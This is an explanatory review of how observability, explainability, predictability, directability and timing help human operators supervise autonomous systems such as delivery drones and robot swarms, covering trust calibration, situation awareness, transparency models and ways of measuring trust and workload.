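# Transparency and Control for Operators of Autonomous AI Systems: Observability, Explainability, Predictability, Directability and Timing

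## What does an operator need from an autonomous system?

An autonomous system carries out a task for stretches of time without a person's commands. Delivery drones, self-driving vehicles, robot swarms and software agents all work this way. Many still have an operator, a person who is responsible for supervising the system and can, at least in principle, step in. For more than four decades, researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have asked what operators need to do this job well. Much of their answer concerns transparency, which is how far a system gives its operator usable information about what it is doing, why, and what it will do next.

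In a hypothetical case, one operator in a control room supervises four delivery drones over a city. Software called the planner chooses each drone's route. When wind, other aircraft or a low battery makes that route worse, the planner changes it in flight without first getting the operator's approval. The new route appears on the operator's map, and the operator can cancel it or order the drone to hold, land or return home. Most reroutes are good, but a few are bad, for instance because the planner's map lacks a crane that a building crew put up yesterday.

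Real jobs look much like this. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a remote pilot at the delivery company FlyTrex who watches up to ten drones at once over the Dallas area but does not fly them. Weather is the most common hazard. Once, the wind rose seconds after take-off and the pilot brought the drone back. FlyTrex requires a federal drone pilot's credential and several weeks of training. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a lighter requirement for drones that fly out of sight. Its *Fact Sheet BVLOS* describes "flight coordinators" who would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary, with no pilot certificate. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under federal review in early December.

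### Supervisory control

This kind of work is called supervisory control, which Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning. For the drone operator, planning means deciding which parcels go out in today's weather, programming means entering destinations and no-fly areas, and monitoring means watching the map. Diagnosing means working out why drone 3 has just turned north, intervening means cancelling the turn, and learning means remembering next week that the planner performs badly in gusts near the river.

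As autonomy rises, less of the flying reaches the operator. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues, 2007) describes the control of an uncrewed aircraft as a set of nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft stable, the next handles navigation (routes, timing and places to avoid), and the outermost is the mission, where someone decides what the flight is for and whether it is succeeding. A check on the aircraft's health runs alongside these loops, and a busy operator drops it first. If an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too, so an operator who has to steer by hand has little attention left for anything else. One person can handle several aircraft only if automation runs the inner loops. The planner in the example has taken over navigation as well as stability, so the operator is mostly left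 to judge decisions that software has already made.

How those decisions reach the operator also matters. Under management by consent, the automation proposes an action and waits for approval. Under management by exception, it acts unless the operator vetoes in time. The drone planner uses management by exception. The experiments that Cummings and colleagues reviewed do not settle which is better. Ruff and colleagues found that, with up to four simulated drones, management by consent gave the best situation awareness and performance and the most trust. In other experiments, management by exception improved performance at scheduling and executing high-level tasks, while performance under management by consent could drop sharply as workload grew, because every decision has to wait for a person.

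Management by exception has its own danger, because silence counts as approval. The US Army's Patriot missile system ran this way in the Iraq war. Its operators had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement, their displays were confusing and often incorrect, and by their own account they lacked training on a very complex system. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Although the operators had a veto, they did not have control, if control means actually succeeding in making outcomes follow one's intentions.

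### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Whether an operator uses a veto depends partly on trust, a word with several meanings. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the system's output or leaving it to act. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and depends on how well it actually performs the task in the conditions at hand.

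Lee and See treat trust as an attitude shaped by beliefs about the automation. This attitude shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow, but often they don't. An operator may trust an automatic function and have no time to switch it on. The drone operator may distrust a reroute but let it stand because drone 1 is losing battery and needs attention first. A questionnaire about trust would not detect either case, so researchers measure attitude and behaviour separately.

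Trust can also fail to match the system in more than one way. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Both are failures of calibration. A separate failure is low resolution, where an operator's trust barely changes when the planner goes from excellent to poor, even if the average level is about right. Trust can be more or less specific to a function as well. A good supervisor of drones might trust the planner to handle wind but not new buildings.

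Errors of reliance have names too. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call overreliance on automation misuse, and its neglect or underuse disuse. Put simply, misuse is relying when one should not, and disuse is not relying when one should. For a single reroute there are four possibilities:

| | Operator lets the reroute stand | Operator cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| **The reroute is right** | Justified reliance | Disuse |
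| **The reroute is wrong** | Misuse | Justified refusal |

The table is a simplification. Reliance is often a matter of degree, as Lee and See point out, and an operator who accepts one bad reroute from a planner with a good record may have followed a sensible policy and been unlucky. But the table does show why more trust is not in itself a good result. Suppose the planner makes 100 reroutes, 90 of them right. The operator at first accepts 80 of the right ones and 3 of the wrong ones. After the company installs a friendlier display, the operator accepts 88 right ones and 9 wrong ones. Reliance has risen from 83 acceptances to 97, and trust has probably risen too. Disuse has fallen from 10 cases to 2, but misuse has tripled. If a wrong reroute can fly a drone into a crane, the new display has done more harm than good.

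Both errors have caused losses. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for a day. Lee and See also cite pilots who left an Airbus A320 on autopilot until it crashed. As an example of disuse, they describe paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace them to designers who ignore how rare the alarmed condition is. Suppose one flight in 1,000 develops a motor fault, and an alarm catches nearly every fault but also sounds on 1% of healthy flights. In 10,000 flights there will be about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones. About ten in eleven alarms are therefore false, even though the detector is rarely wrong on any one flight, and operators may learn from experience to ignore it. Parasuraman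 and Riley call the deeper fault abuse, by which they mean that designers automate functions, and managers install them, without due regard for the effects on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever was not automated.

### Situation awareness, workload and the automation conundrum

To tell a good reroute from a bad one, the operator has to know what is going on. In the standard account, human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. The drone operator perceives that drone 3 has left its planned line, understands that the planner is avoiding a band of strong wind, and projects that the detour will bring the drone to the customer with almost no battery for the trip home. An operator can perceive the change without understanding it or projecting its result,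 and a map with four moving dots supports little more than perception. In slides titled *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (2018), Endsley adds that the supervisor has to keep track of the automation as well as the task and the surroundings, and that people often understand the automation's state and actions poorly.

Operators who lose track of what a machine is doing need time to catch up, which limits how many machines one person can supervise. Suppose a drone can fly for nine minutes unattended and then needs one minute of the operator's attention. In principle, one person could serve ten such drones in rotation. If the operator also needs two minutes to work out what each drone has been doing before acting, one person can serve only four. The study *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* added such delays to a simulation, counting the time operators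 take to reorient and interact, the time vehicles spend in a queue, and the time lost when awareness lapses. Predicted capacity fell by up to 67%, and lost awareness was the main cause. Even in a highly automated system where operators step in only for exceptions and queues should be short, lapses of awareness alone reduced predicted capacity by 36%.

Workload is the mental and physical demand that a task puts on the operator. It is related to how well the operator understands the situation, but a busy operator can understand it well and an idle one poorly. Automation tends to reduce workload in quiet periods, when it was already low. At critical moments it often increases workload, because the operator must diagnose an unfamiliar problem and take over at once.

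Bainbridge (1983) observed that automation leaves the operator with two kinds of task, monitoring the system and taking over (or calling someone more experienced) when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill to stabilise the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault, and people lose both without practice. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes a wider problem, the automation conundrum, in which the more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its supervisors are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when needed.

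Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, lists several reasons operators lose awareness of what an automated system is doing: poor displays, failing vigilance, complacency, and the loss of engagement that comes with watching instead of doing. An operator who has seen 2,000 good reroutes has little reason to study the next one. Slides from a US National Academies workshop describe a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier experiments) by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, which found that at higher degrees of automation, people looked less at the underlying process and did not notice when the automation failed. Operators may also not notice that their own awareness has slipped, and so see no need to look harder. Endsley cites a review of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own awareness correlated very poorly with objective tests of it.

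Supervisors depend on a mental model of how a system behaves and where it is weak. That mental model is harder to form and keep accurate when the system learns from data, because machine learning produces no explicit rules to study and an update may make an accurate mental model wrong.

Despite the conundrum, a more reliable system can still let fewer errors through, even though its operator misses a larger share of them. If a planner makes 100 serious errors a year and its operator misses 20% of them, 20 get through. If a better planner makes 10 and the operator, now paying less attention, misses 80%, only 8 get through. But the operator now catches only 20% of errors instead of 80%, and an organisation that still counts on the earlier level of protection will misjudge its risk. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reaches a compatible conclusion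 from three case studies: a human in the loop cannot prevent all accidents or errors.

### Two meanings of transparency

Better information might keep the supervisor ready without giving up what the automation does well. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) discuss this as a potential "free lunch" and explain why it might not be free. Having more to read could raise the operator's workload, although a good display could equally spare the operator the effort of guessing. This remedy is usually called transparency, but the word has two nearly opposite meanings in the literature.

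In teleoperation, where a person controls a distant robot by hand, "transparent" means that the operator can see through the system without noticing it. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018) describes the ideal as a robot that follows the operator's movements exactly, while the operator perceives the remote place as if no technology stood in between. Delay in the communication link makes the system less transparent. A good exoskeleton is transparent in the same sense, because it moves with the wearer without any resistance the wearer can feel.

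An operator can see into a transparent system well enough to tell what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses "transparency" in this sense for people who oversee AI systems, and includes both a live view of the system's actions and a later explanation of the reasons for them.

The drone operator might want each kind of transparency at different moments. To fly drone 3 home by joystick, the operator needs a sharp camera picture, no lag, and equipment they barely notice. To supervise the planner, they need a display that makes its reasons and forecasts hard to overlook. An interface that hid the planner completely would count as transparent under one definition but not the other. From here on, transparency means being able to see into the system.

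Even so, a display can show a great deal without making the operator any less likely to accept the route that leads to the crane. Researchers have therefore named more specific properties, including whether the operator can observe the system, understand its reasons, predict its behaviour and redirect it, all early enough to affect the outcome. Which of these properties let an operator rely on the system when it is right and take over when it is wrong?

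## Which transparency factors have been named, and how do they relate?

Researchers have not agreed on a single list of transparency factors, or on what kind of thing transparency is. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier definitions, which describe it as a process, a method, a mechanism, a property, an explanation and a quality of an interface, among other things. Alonso and de la Puente call it a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's phrase for a term with many meanings. Narrower terms are more useful for designing the drone operator's screen, and five of them keep recurring: observability, explainability, predictability, directability and timing.

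### From teamwork to barriers to trust

Predictability and directability come from research on how people work together. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) lists four requirements for any activity that people must coordinate. The participants must agree to work together, be predictable to one another, be able to direct one another, and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. The ten challenges restate these requirements for machines.

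In this account, predictability means that each member of a team can foresee what the others will do well enough to plan around it. Skilled teams develop it through long experience together, while bureaucracies with high staff turnover rely on written procedures instead. Directability is the capacity to assess and deliberately modify what the others are doing as conditions and priorities change. Both are mutual, so to meet the full requirement, a planner and a drone operator would each have to anticipate the other. In 2004, Klein and colleagues saw no existing or foreseeable automation that could enter fully into the agreements people make with each other.

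Klein and colleagues treat observability as a means to predictability rather than as one of the four requirements. It appears in their fifth challenge, that machines must make their status and intentions obvious to the people around them. Their example is the flight management system on airliners, which often left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. They note that their advice conflicts with the ideal of a machine nobody notices, which is the other meaning of transparency.

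Directability also supports predictability through what Klein and colleagues call policies, which are explicit limits on autonomous behaviour that people can change while the system runs. If the drone operator bans flights below 80 metres over the building district, the planner's behaviour there becomes easier to predict, however it chooses its routes. Adaptability can have the opposite effect, because a system that keeps adjusting to its operator's habits may become harder to predict, and the operator may then hesitate to adapt to it. Signalling, monitoring and staying predictable all take time and effort, and the last of the ten challenges is to limit how much.

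Bradshaw and Feltovich, two of the 2004 authors, also co-wrote *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), which made interdependence between people and robots the starting point for design. Slides from IHMC (2017), the Florida research institute where Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich worked, define interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage their dependencies in a joint activity. The slides list observability, predictability and directability as the three requirements for supporting it. Observability now had the same standing as the other two, and designers could use a procedure called interdependence analysis to work out what each party needed from the other.

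The three terms reached defence policy in 2016, when the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, published its *Summer Study on Autonomy*. The board identified six barriers to human trust in autonomous systems. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani, Stowers and colleagues, 2018) lists among them "low observability, predictability, directability, and auditability" and a poor mutual understanding of common goals. Auditability, the new term, is the ability to reconstruct afterwards what a system did, which helps an accident investigator more than an operator with a drone in the air.

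The purpose of the list had also changed. Klein and colleagues wanted people and machines to coordinate, while the board was looking for obstacles to trust. More trust can come with worse decisions, as it did with the friendlier display.

### Where the definitions diverge

*Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) defines **observability** most narrowly, as the ability to be perceived. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) adapts a list by McDermott and colleagues and defines it as the visibility of the machine's and the human's task progress. Alonso and de la Puente also include the machine's reasons, classing as observability a definition by Miller on which a person can readily know an automated system's "mechanisms and rationale". For drone 3, a moving dot on a map would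 satisfy the narrowest definition, while Miller's would also require the band of wind and the rule that made the planner avoid it. From here on, observability covers the system's state, actions and intentions, and explainability covers its reasons.

Even on the narrow definition, displaying information does not ensure that anyone perceives it. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander telephoned a staff member to check that they had noticed it, because the commander could not tell through the technology.

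**Explainability** has the widest range of meanings. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of the ethics of human teams working with robot swarms, defines it as giving context-appropriate reasons for autonomous actions, to help people anticipate and intervene. The reasons should be selective, fitted to the person's role and delivered just in time, because raw transparency can overwhelm people. Kim and Hinds, whom Alonso and de la Puente quote, instead define transparency itself as a robot offering explanations of its actions. DARPA, the US defence research agency, expects an explanation interface to show users why the system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. Such an interface would also cover predictability and part of directability.

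Explainability can be defined more narrowly as how well a system can convey the reasons for what it does or recommends, which keeps it distinct from the other factors. For example, "Strong wind on the planned line" explains drone 3's turn, while "The map is a month old and lacks recent cranes" helps the operator predict where the planner is likely to fail, which is a matter of predictability. The same on-screen message can serve both purposes.

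Definitions of **predictability** mix two properties, regular behaviour and advance notice. A lift is predictable because it behaves regularly, although it displays only an arrow. Cleland-Huang and colleagues instead focus on advance notice, defining predictability as transparency of future intentions, states and activities. An erratic planner could score well on that definition if it displayed every turn a minute ahead. Neither property ensures that the operator can foresee failure. A planner that always follows its announced route, and always ignores cranes put up since its last map update, is regular and gives notice, but an operator who does not know the map is out of date will not foresee the collision. The predictability that matters for supervision is how well the operator can foresee what the system will do, including where it will fail.

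Definitions of **directability** differ over how deep the operator's influence should go. Roundtree and colleagues, following Chen and colleagues, define it as the operator's ability to guide problem solving. Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe it as redirecting the machine's resources, activities and priorities. For example, cancelling a reroute changes an activity, while setting the planner to favour spare battery over punctuality changes a priority and so affects every later route. A useful definition should cover both kinds of change, as well as the power to stop the system. Directability is not the same as control, because an operator who can send drone 3 anywhere may still send it into worse wind.

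**Timing** rarely gets a definition of its own. Here it means when information, or a chance to intervene, arrives relative to when the operator needs it. Klein and colleagues describe how automation can compensate for the uneven lift caused by ice on one wing without any sign to the crew until it nears the limit of what it can correct. The crew then takes over late and unprepared. An earlier warning could use the same words as a late one but would give the crew time to prepare. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, which tends to go off too early or too late. Cleland-Huang and colleagues add that a static snapshot of a robot's state can be out of date within seconds, before a person has finished thinking about it. Opportunities to act also expire. A cancel command is useless once the drone has reached the crane.

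### What a system should convey

Two models organise the content of transparency instead of listing its qualities. The better known is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT model, which Chen and colleagues first published in 2014. It borrows the three levels of Endsley's account of situation awareness and turns them into three levels of information for a display:

- Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals, intentions and plans.
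- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it takes into account.
- Level 3 covers its projections: future states, likely consequences, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty in all of these.

For drone 3, level 1 might read "diverting north, same customer". Level 2 would add that the planner is avoiding wind and saving battery for the trip home. Level 3 would add an arrival time, the expected battery charge on landing, and how uncertain the wind forecast is. The levels correspond roughly to observability, explainability and predictability, where predictability means advance notice.

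Endsley's levels build on each other, since a person cannot understand what they have not perceived. Chen and colleagues call the SAT levels independent, so a designer could show a forecast without the reasoning behind it. This independence in display design does not imply that a forecast helps an operator equally with and without the reasoning. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment that adds the levels cumulatively for a simulated robot that carries an infantry squad's supplies. Such an experiment cannot test whether the reasoning matters to the forecast's usefulness, because it never shows the forecast without the reasoning.

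Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, objected that earlier work had mostly reduced transparency to explanations of a robot's behaviour. Lyons divides transparency by direction. Robot-to-human transparency is what the system conveys about itself and its view of the world. Two of its four parts are the intentional model and the task model. The intentional model covers the robot's purpose and the broad rules it follows, including whether it may ever override a human order. The task model covers its current goal, progress, errors and abilities in the present conditions. For example, an operator who sees a rescue drone hover over one spot for a long time needs to know its current goal to interpret the hovering. It is normal if the drone is checking a victim for signs of life, but something has gone wrong if the drone is supposed to be flying back to base.

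The analytical model covers how the robot makes decisions. For example, an operator who knows that the robot combines satellite images with ground sensor readings can take over navigation if they learn that someone has tampered with the sensors. The environment model covers terrain, weather, hostile activity and time limits, and how these affect the robot, such as sensors that work less well at higher altitudes.

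Robot-of-human transparency concerns the system's picture of the people it works with. Its teamwork model covers who is responsible for which task and how much autonomy the robot currently has. Its human state model covers the operator's workload, emotions and fatigue. Lyons wants the system to communicate both models as well as have them. If the drone planner estimated the operator's workload from mouse movements and held back messages during busy spells without saying so, the operator would not know about this model and might take the silence as good news.

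Lyons also puts some of this content outside the interface, in training, where operators can learn a robot's purpose and decision methods before the first flight. Chen and colleagues originally defined transparency as a quality of an interface, so a poor display would count as opaque even if its operator were well trained. Both models are checklists for designers, and neither is based on a test of its categories. The SAT model has become influential partly because its levels are easy to turn into experimental conditions.

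### The concept map

Checklists don't show how the factors affect one another. Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams (2019) examined this for robot swarms in *Transparency*. From research on many kinds of human-machine system, they collected factors that affect transparency or are affected by it, and looked for relations between them. Adams has since described transparency as the overall concept that covers what people need to understand a robot's intent, plans and reasoning, and as broader than trust and explainability.

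Roundtree and colleagues drew part of this scheme as a concept map for their 2020 experiment, in which one person supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones. The map links seven direct factors straight to transparency: explainability, usability, performance, information, understanding, observability and directability. The indirect factors connect to transparency only through other factors. They include timing, predictability, control, reliability, capability, effectiveness, efficiency, justification, satisfaction, workload and situation awareness.

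"Indirect" is thus a statement about where the lines run. The paths are easiest to follow in the case of the four delivery drones, starting with timing. Roundtree and colleagues argue that designers must fit the timing and quantity of information to the operator's capabilities, and to the limits of the system and the task, if the system is to be explainable. That gives a chain:

capability → timing → explainability → transparency

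Suppose the planner displays its reason for drone 3's turn while the operator is landing drone 1 in a gust. The operator can attend to only one of the drones (capability), so the reason appears when the operator can't read it (timing). The turn is left unexplained to the operator (explainability), who then has less usable information about the system (transparency).

Reliability takes another route. Poor judgements may follow, Roundtree and colleagues write, if operators do not understand how reliable the system's algorithm is, for instance because their training was inadequate:

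reliability → understanding → transparency

An operator who has learned that the planner deals well with wind but poorly with new buildings understands the system better than one who knows only that it is "95% reliable".

The route from control passes through the results of the work. If both the operator and the swarm can control parts of a decision, the team can be more effective and efficient, and so perform better:

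control → effectiveness → performance → transparency

The last arrow is puzzling because delivering more parcels does not obviously make a team's planner easier to see into.

Roundtree and colleagues rank the direct factors by total degree, which is a simple count:

total degree = number of links in + number of links out

One fragment of the map has seven links. Capability leads to timing, timing and information both lead to explainability, and explainability leads to understanding. Explainability, information and understanding also each link to transparency. A factor's degree is the number of links into and out of it, so explainability has a degree of 4, timing, information and understanding each have 2, and capability has 1. On the larger map, the three direct factors with the highest degree are explainability, usability and performance, and Roundtree and colleagues built their research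 questions around them. Observable and directable rank low because they have few links.

### Testing the map

The lines in the map come from reading the literature, not from experiments that changed one factor and measured its effect on another. They have no strengths attached, so the map shows well-supported and speculative links the same way. Roundtree and colleagues added relations after running correlation analyses on their swarm data, but those relations tie particular measurements to factors and do not show that one factor causes another. To test the arrow from timing to explainability, an experimenter could give two groups of operators the same explanation for a drone's reroute, worded identically, ten seconds before the reroute for one group and ten seconds after it for the other, and then ask both groups why the drone turned.

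A factor's degree also depends on which factors the researchers chose to include in the map. The version that Roundtree and colleagues published in March 2020 had five direct factors. Observable and directable were not among them, but both had been added by September. Control and reliability were added to the indirect factors based on research on human-swarm interaction, and memorability was added so that the experimenters could assess one of their measures. These decisions are reasonable for planning an experiment, but they mean that a factor's rank can change when the study changes, without any new evidence about the factor.

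Splitting or merging factors also changes the counts. In the map, "directable" is a direct factor and "control" is an indirect one, though both concern the operator's influence over the swarm. Roundtree and colleagues treated the number of "investigate" commands, which an operator used to steer the swarm towards a target, as a measure of "control" and not of "directable". If the two factors were merged, the combined factor would have more links than "directable" has now.

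For these reasons, a low degree is weak evidence that directability matters little. It could equally mean that few researchers had written about its connections. Even an accurate count would measure how many connections a factor has, not how much depends on it. For example, if the drone is heading for the crane, the command that stops it may matter more than all the explanations on the screen.

The line from timing has a similar weakness because it connects timing to the other factors only through explainability, while timing seems to affect each of them separately. A position report that arrives 20 seconds late makes drone 3 harder to observe, even though no explanation is involved, and a late command makes the drone harder to direct.

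Performance raises a more serious problem, because Roundtree and colleagues list it as a factor that affects transparency and also use it to assess transparency. In the March paper they concluded that an abstract display of the swarm "provided better transparency", partly because teams using it performed better. If higher performance counts as evidence of transparency, no result could disprove the claim that transparency improves performance. If the delivery company replaced the planner with one that makes half as many errors and left the operator's screen unchanged, performance would rise. A measure that includes performance would then record a gain in transparency, even though the operator could see no further into the system than before. Situation awareness and workload raise the same problem, because the map shows them as indirect factors and the accompanying text describes them as things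 that poor design makes worse.

The map can be read charitably as describing a feedback loop. Roundtree and colleagues say that some of their factors affect transparency while others are influenced by it, and an operator who sees good results over several weeks could learn what the planner does well. Such loops are common and logically sound, but researchers studying one must measure transparency and performance separately and at different times to tell which came first. The map works better as a reminder of what to look at. A designer who had thought only about explanations would learn from it to consider timing and the operator's capabilities too.

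### Is the power to redirect part of transparency?

Other researchers arrange the same factors differently. *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture* (Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues, 2021) makes transparency the overarching concept and places interpretability (roughly, how readily a person can make sense of a system's workings), explainability and predictability beneath it. Transparency then contributes to situation awareness, which in turn contributes to trustworthy teamwork. Cleland-Huang and colleagues, following McDermott, sort eight factors into three groups: transparency (observability and predictability), coordination (directability, calibrated trust and common ground), and augmented cognition (the remaining three factors, such as directing people's attention to critical problems).

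| | Observability | Explainability | Predictability | Directability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues, coactive design | Equal requirement | Not listed | Equal requirement | Equal requirement |
| Chen and colleagues, original SAT model | Roughly level 1 | Roughly level 2 | Roughly level 3 | Absent |
| Roundtree and colleagues, concept map | Direct factor | Direct factor | Indirect factor | Direct factor |
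| Hepworth and colleagues | Not listed | Part of transparency | Part of transparency | Not listed |
| Cleland-Huang and colleagues | Part of transparency | Not listed | Part of transparency | Part of coordination |

Of these five arrangements, only the concept map lists timing. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* also differs from the others because it treats explainability as a factor alongside transparency rather than as part of it. It places traceability, the ability to reconstruct a swarm's behaviour afterwards, at the same level.

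Much of the disagreement is about labels and has few consequences. The drone operator's screen would look much the same whether observability is called a part of transparency or a cause of it. It matters more whether directability is part of transparency, because that decides whether a system that people can see into but cannot redirect counts as fully transparent.

Roundtree and colleagues define transparency as providing easily usable information in an exchange between operators and robots. This supports including control as a factor, since a command is information that the operator gives the robot. Giving commands can also help operators understand the system. In the swarm experiment, one group of operators perceived the swarm's state better when they had to steer its decisions themselves, and Roundtree and colleagues suggest that the steering may be why. In 2018, Chen and colleagues extended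 the SAT model to "bidirectional" transparency. For the supply-carrying robot, they planned to build controls into the robot's display, which they call its transparency module, so that a person could change the priority of a constraint. Lyons also wanted operators to be able to switch a robot between levels of automation, and discussed this under transparency.

However, either property can exist without the other. A customer who follows a parcel on a detailed live map, with reasons and forecasts, can see a great deal but can't redirect the parcel. The operator of a sealed machine with an emergency stop can halt it but can't see what is happening inside. Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which an automated system pushed the nose down in response to an incorrect estimate of the aircraft's angle, while the pilots struggled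 to bring it up. The pilots could tell that the nose was dropping, but their commands did not stop it.

An example from Chen and colleagues shows how the two properties work together. A planning system reports that its plan takes account of constraints x, y and z. The operator has an intelligence report the system lacks, realises that z no longer matters, and tells the system to ignore it. Without the explanation, the operator might not have noticed that the plan could be improved, but the operator could correct it only because the design also included a way to remove constraints.

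Information about what the operator can change, how, and until when is part of both directability and transparency. Alonso and de la Puente include how to correct errors among the things a robot should communicate. If the drone operator's screen shows "cancel possible for the next 12 seconds", that message provides transparency, but directability also depends on whether the drone turns when the operator presses cancel.

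Keeping the factors separate is better, mainly because their remedies differ. An operator who lets a bad reroute stand may have missed the problem or may have had no workable way to fix it, and a single transparency score would not distinguish the two. Separate factors also allow a simple experiment. Some operators would see the planner's reasons and others would not, and within each group some could change the route while others could only accept or cancel it. The results would show whether reasons help by themselves or only when operators can also change the route.

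## How are trust, reliance and control measured?

To find out whether a new display helps the drone operator, an experimenter can ask the operator about the planner, test what the operator knows, record which reroutes the operator accepts, or check whether the drones end up where the operator wanted them. These measures can disagree, so a display may do well on one and badly on another.

### Asking operators for their opinion

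Most trust scores come from questionnaires. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* identifies a 12-item checklist by Jian and colleagues (2000) as the most frequently used. The checklist treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes a version for an aid that helps people detect undersea threats. People rate statements about the aid's reliability and integrity, and about deception, suspicion and the risk of harm, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Because 12 items take time to answer, *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* derives a short form, using statistics such as how closely each item correlates with the rest of the scale.

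Questionnaires can reasonably measure attitudes, but they are a poor substitute for observing behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in that behaviour. Behaviour can also change when trust does not. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), people corrected more of their own mistakes by following an AI's advice when it came with explanations, but average trust was 4.40 out of 7 with explanations and 4.45 without.

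The timing of a measurement also affects what it can show. Verhagen (2026), in the TU Delft thesis *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, reports an experiment in which 80 people searched a simulated disaster area with a virtual agent. The agent advised them three times on whether to shelter from coming rain, and its second piece of advice was wrong. Participants rated their trust only after learning whether each piece of advice was right, so their ratings could reflect the outcome but not explain the earlier decision. The software also logged a running rate of appropriate reliance. Someone who blindly followed all three pieces of advice would have scored 100%, then 50%, then 67%, as if their judgement had worsened and then partly recovered.

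Questionnaires can also measure how transparent a system seems. Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, present a scale of 26 statements, each rated from 1 to 7, in three groups:

- Illegibility (10 items), such as "The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me."
- Explainability (7 items), such as "The robot provides clear explanations for its actions."
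- Predictability (9 items), such as "It is easy for me to foresee the robot's future actions."

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested 64 statements on 322 people, who saw pictures of a robot heading for its charging station. Eight versions of the pictures set the robot's legibility (how clear it is what the robot is doing), explainability and predictability each to high or low. A factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike, cut the list to 26 statements in three groups. In a second experiment, 901 people watched a video of a robot called Pepper and answered in English, German or Italian. The more transparent version scored about two points higher overall, and the three groups fitted the answers better than the main alternatives did, though the fit was weaker in German. People answering in different languages also seemed to use some statements differently, so comparisons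 of average scores between countries need care.

The scale detects large differences in how transparent a robot seems, but it is less good at identifying which quality produced them. In the first experiment, changing the robot's explainability affected the Predictability score more than changing its predictability did (partial η², a measure of effect size, was 0.12 for explainability and 0.07 for predictability). Explanations made people feel better able to foresee the robot's actions, but the scale does not test whether they could. The participants also watched a robot instead of working with one. None of the 26 statements concerns redirecting the robot or getting information in time, so the scale does not cover directability or timing.

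### Testing knowledge and rating workload

Situation-awareness probes ask operators questions that have right answers, rather than asking for their opinions. The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). As Verhagen describes it, researchers first work out what the operator needs to know to do the job, then freeze a simulation at random moments and ask the operator about those things. The score is the share of correct answers. The drone operator might have to say which drone has the least battery (perception), why drone 3 turned north (understanding) and which parcel will arrive late (projection). Verhagen also suggests using such questions to test how well people understand the robot's decisions. This would show whether an explanation had worked, not just whether people liked it.

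Researchers can freeze the task in a simulator but not during real operations over a city. Freezing can also underrate an operator who has not memorised the battery levels but knows where to find them. Other researchers leave the task running and the display visible, ask a question, and time the operator's answer. This is closer to real work, but a slow answer may only mean that the operator was busy, and the question adds to the operator's workload. With either method, an operator who answers correctly may still fail to act on that knowledge.

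The standard questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they did. In the full version, they also pick which of each pair contributed more to their workload, and the researcher uses these choices to weight the ratings. Many studies average the six ratings without weights.

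A single workload rating taken after half an hour combines long quiet periods with the two minutes when things went wrong. A low score is also ambiguous, because the operator may have found the display easy to use or may have stopped checking the planner's work. Researchers can distinguish these cases only if they also record how many of the planner's errors the operator caught.

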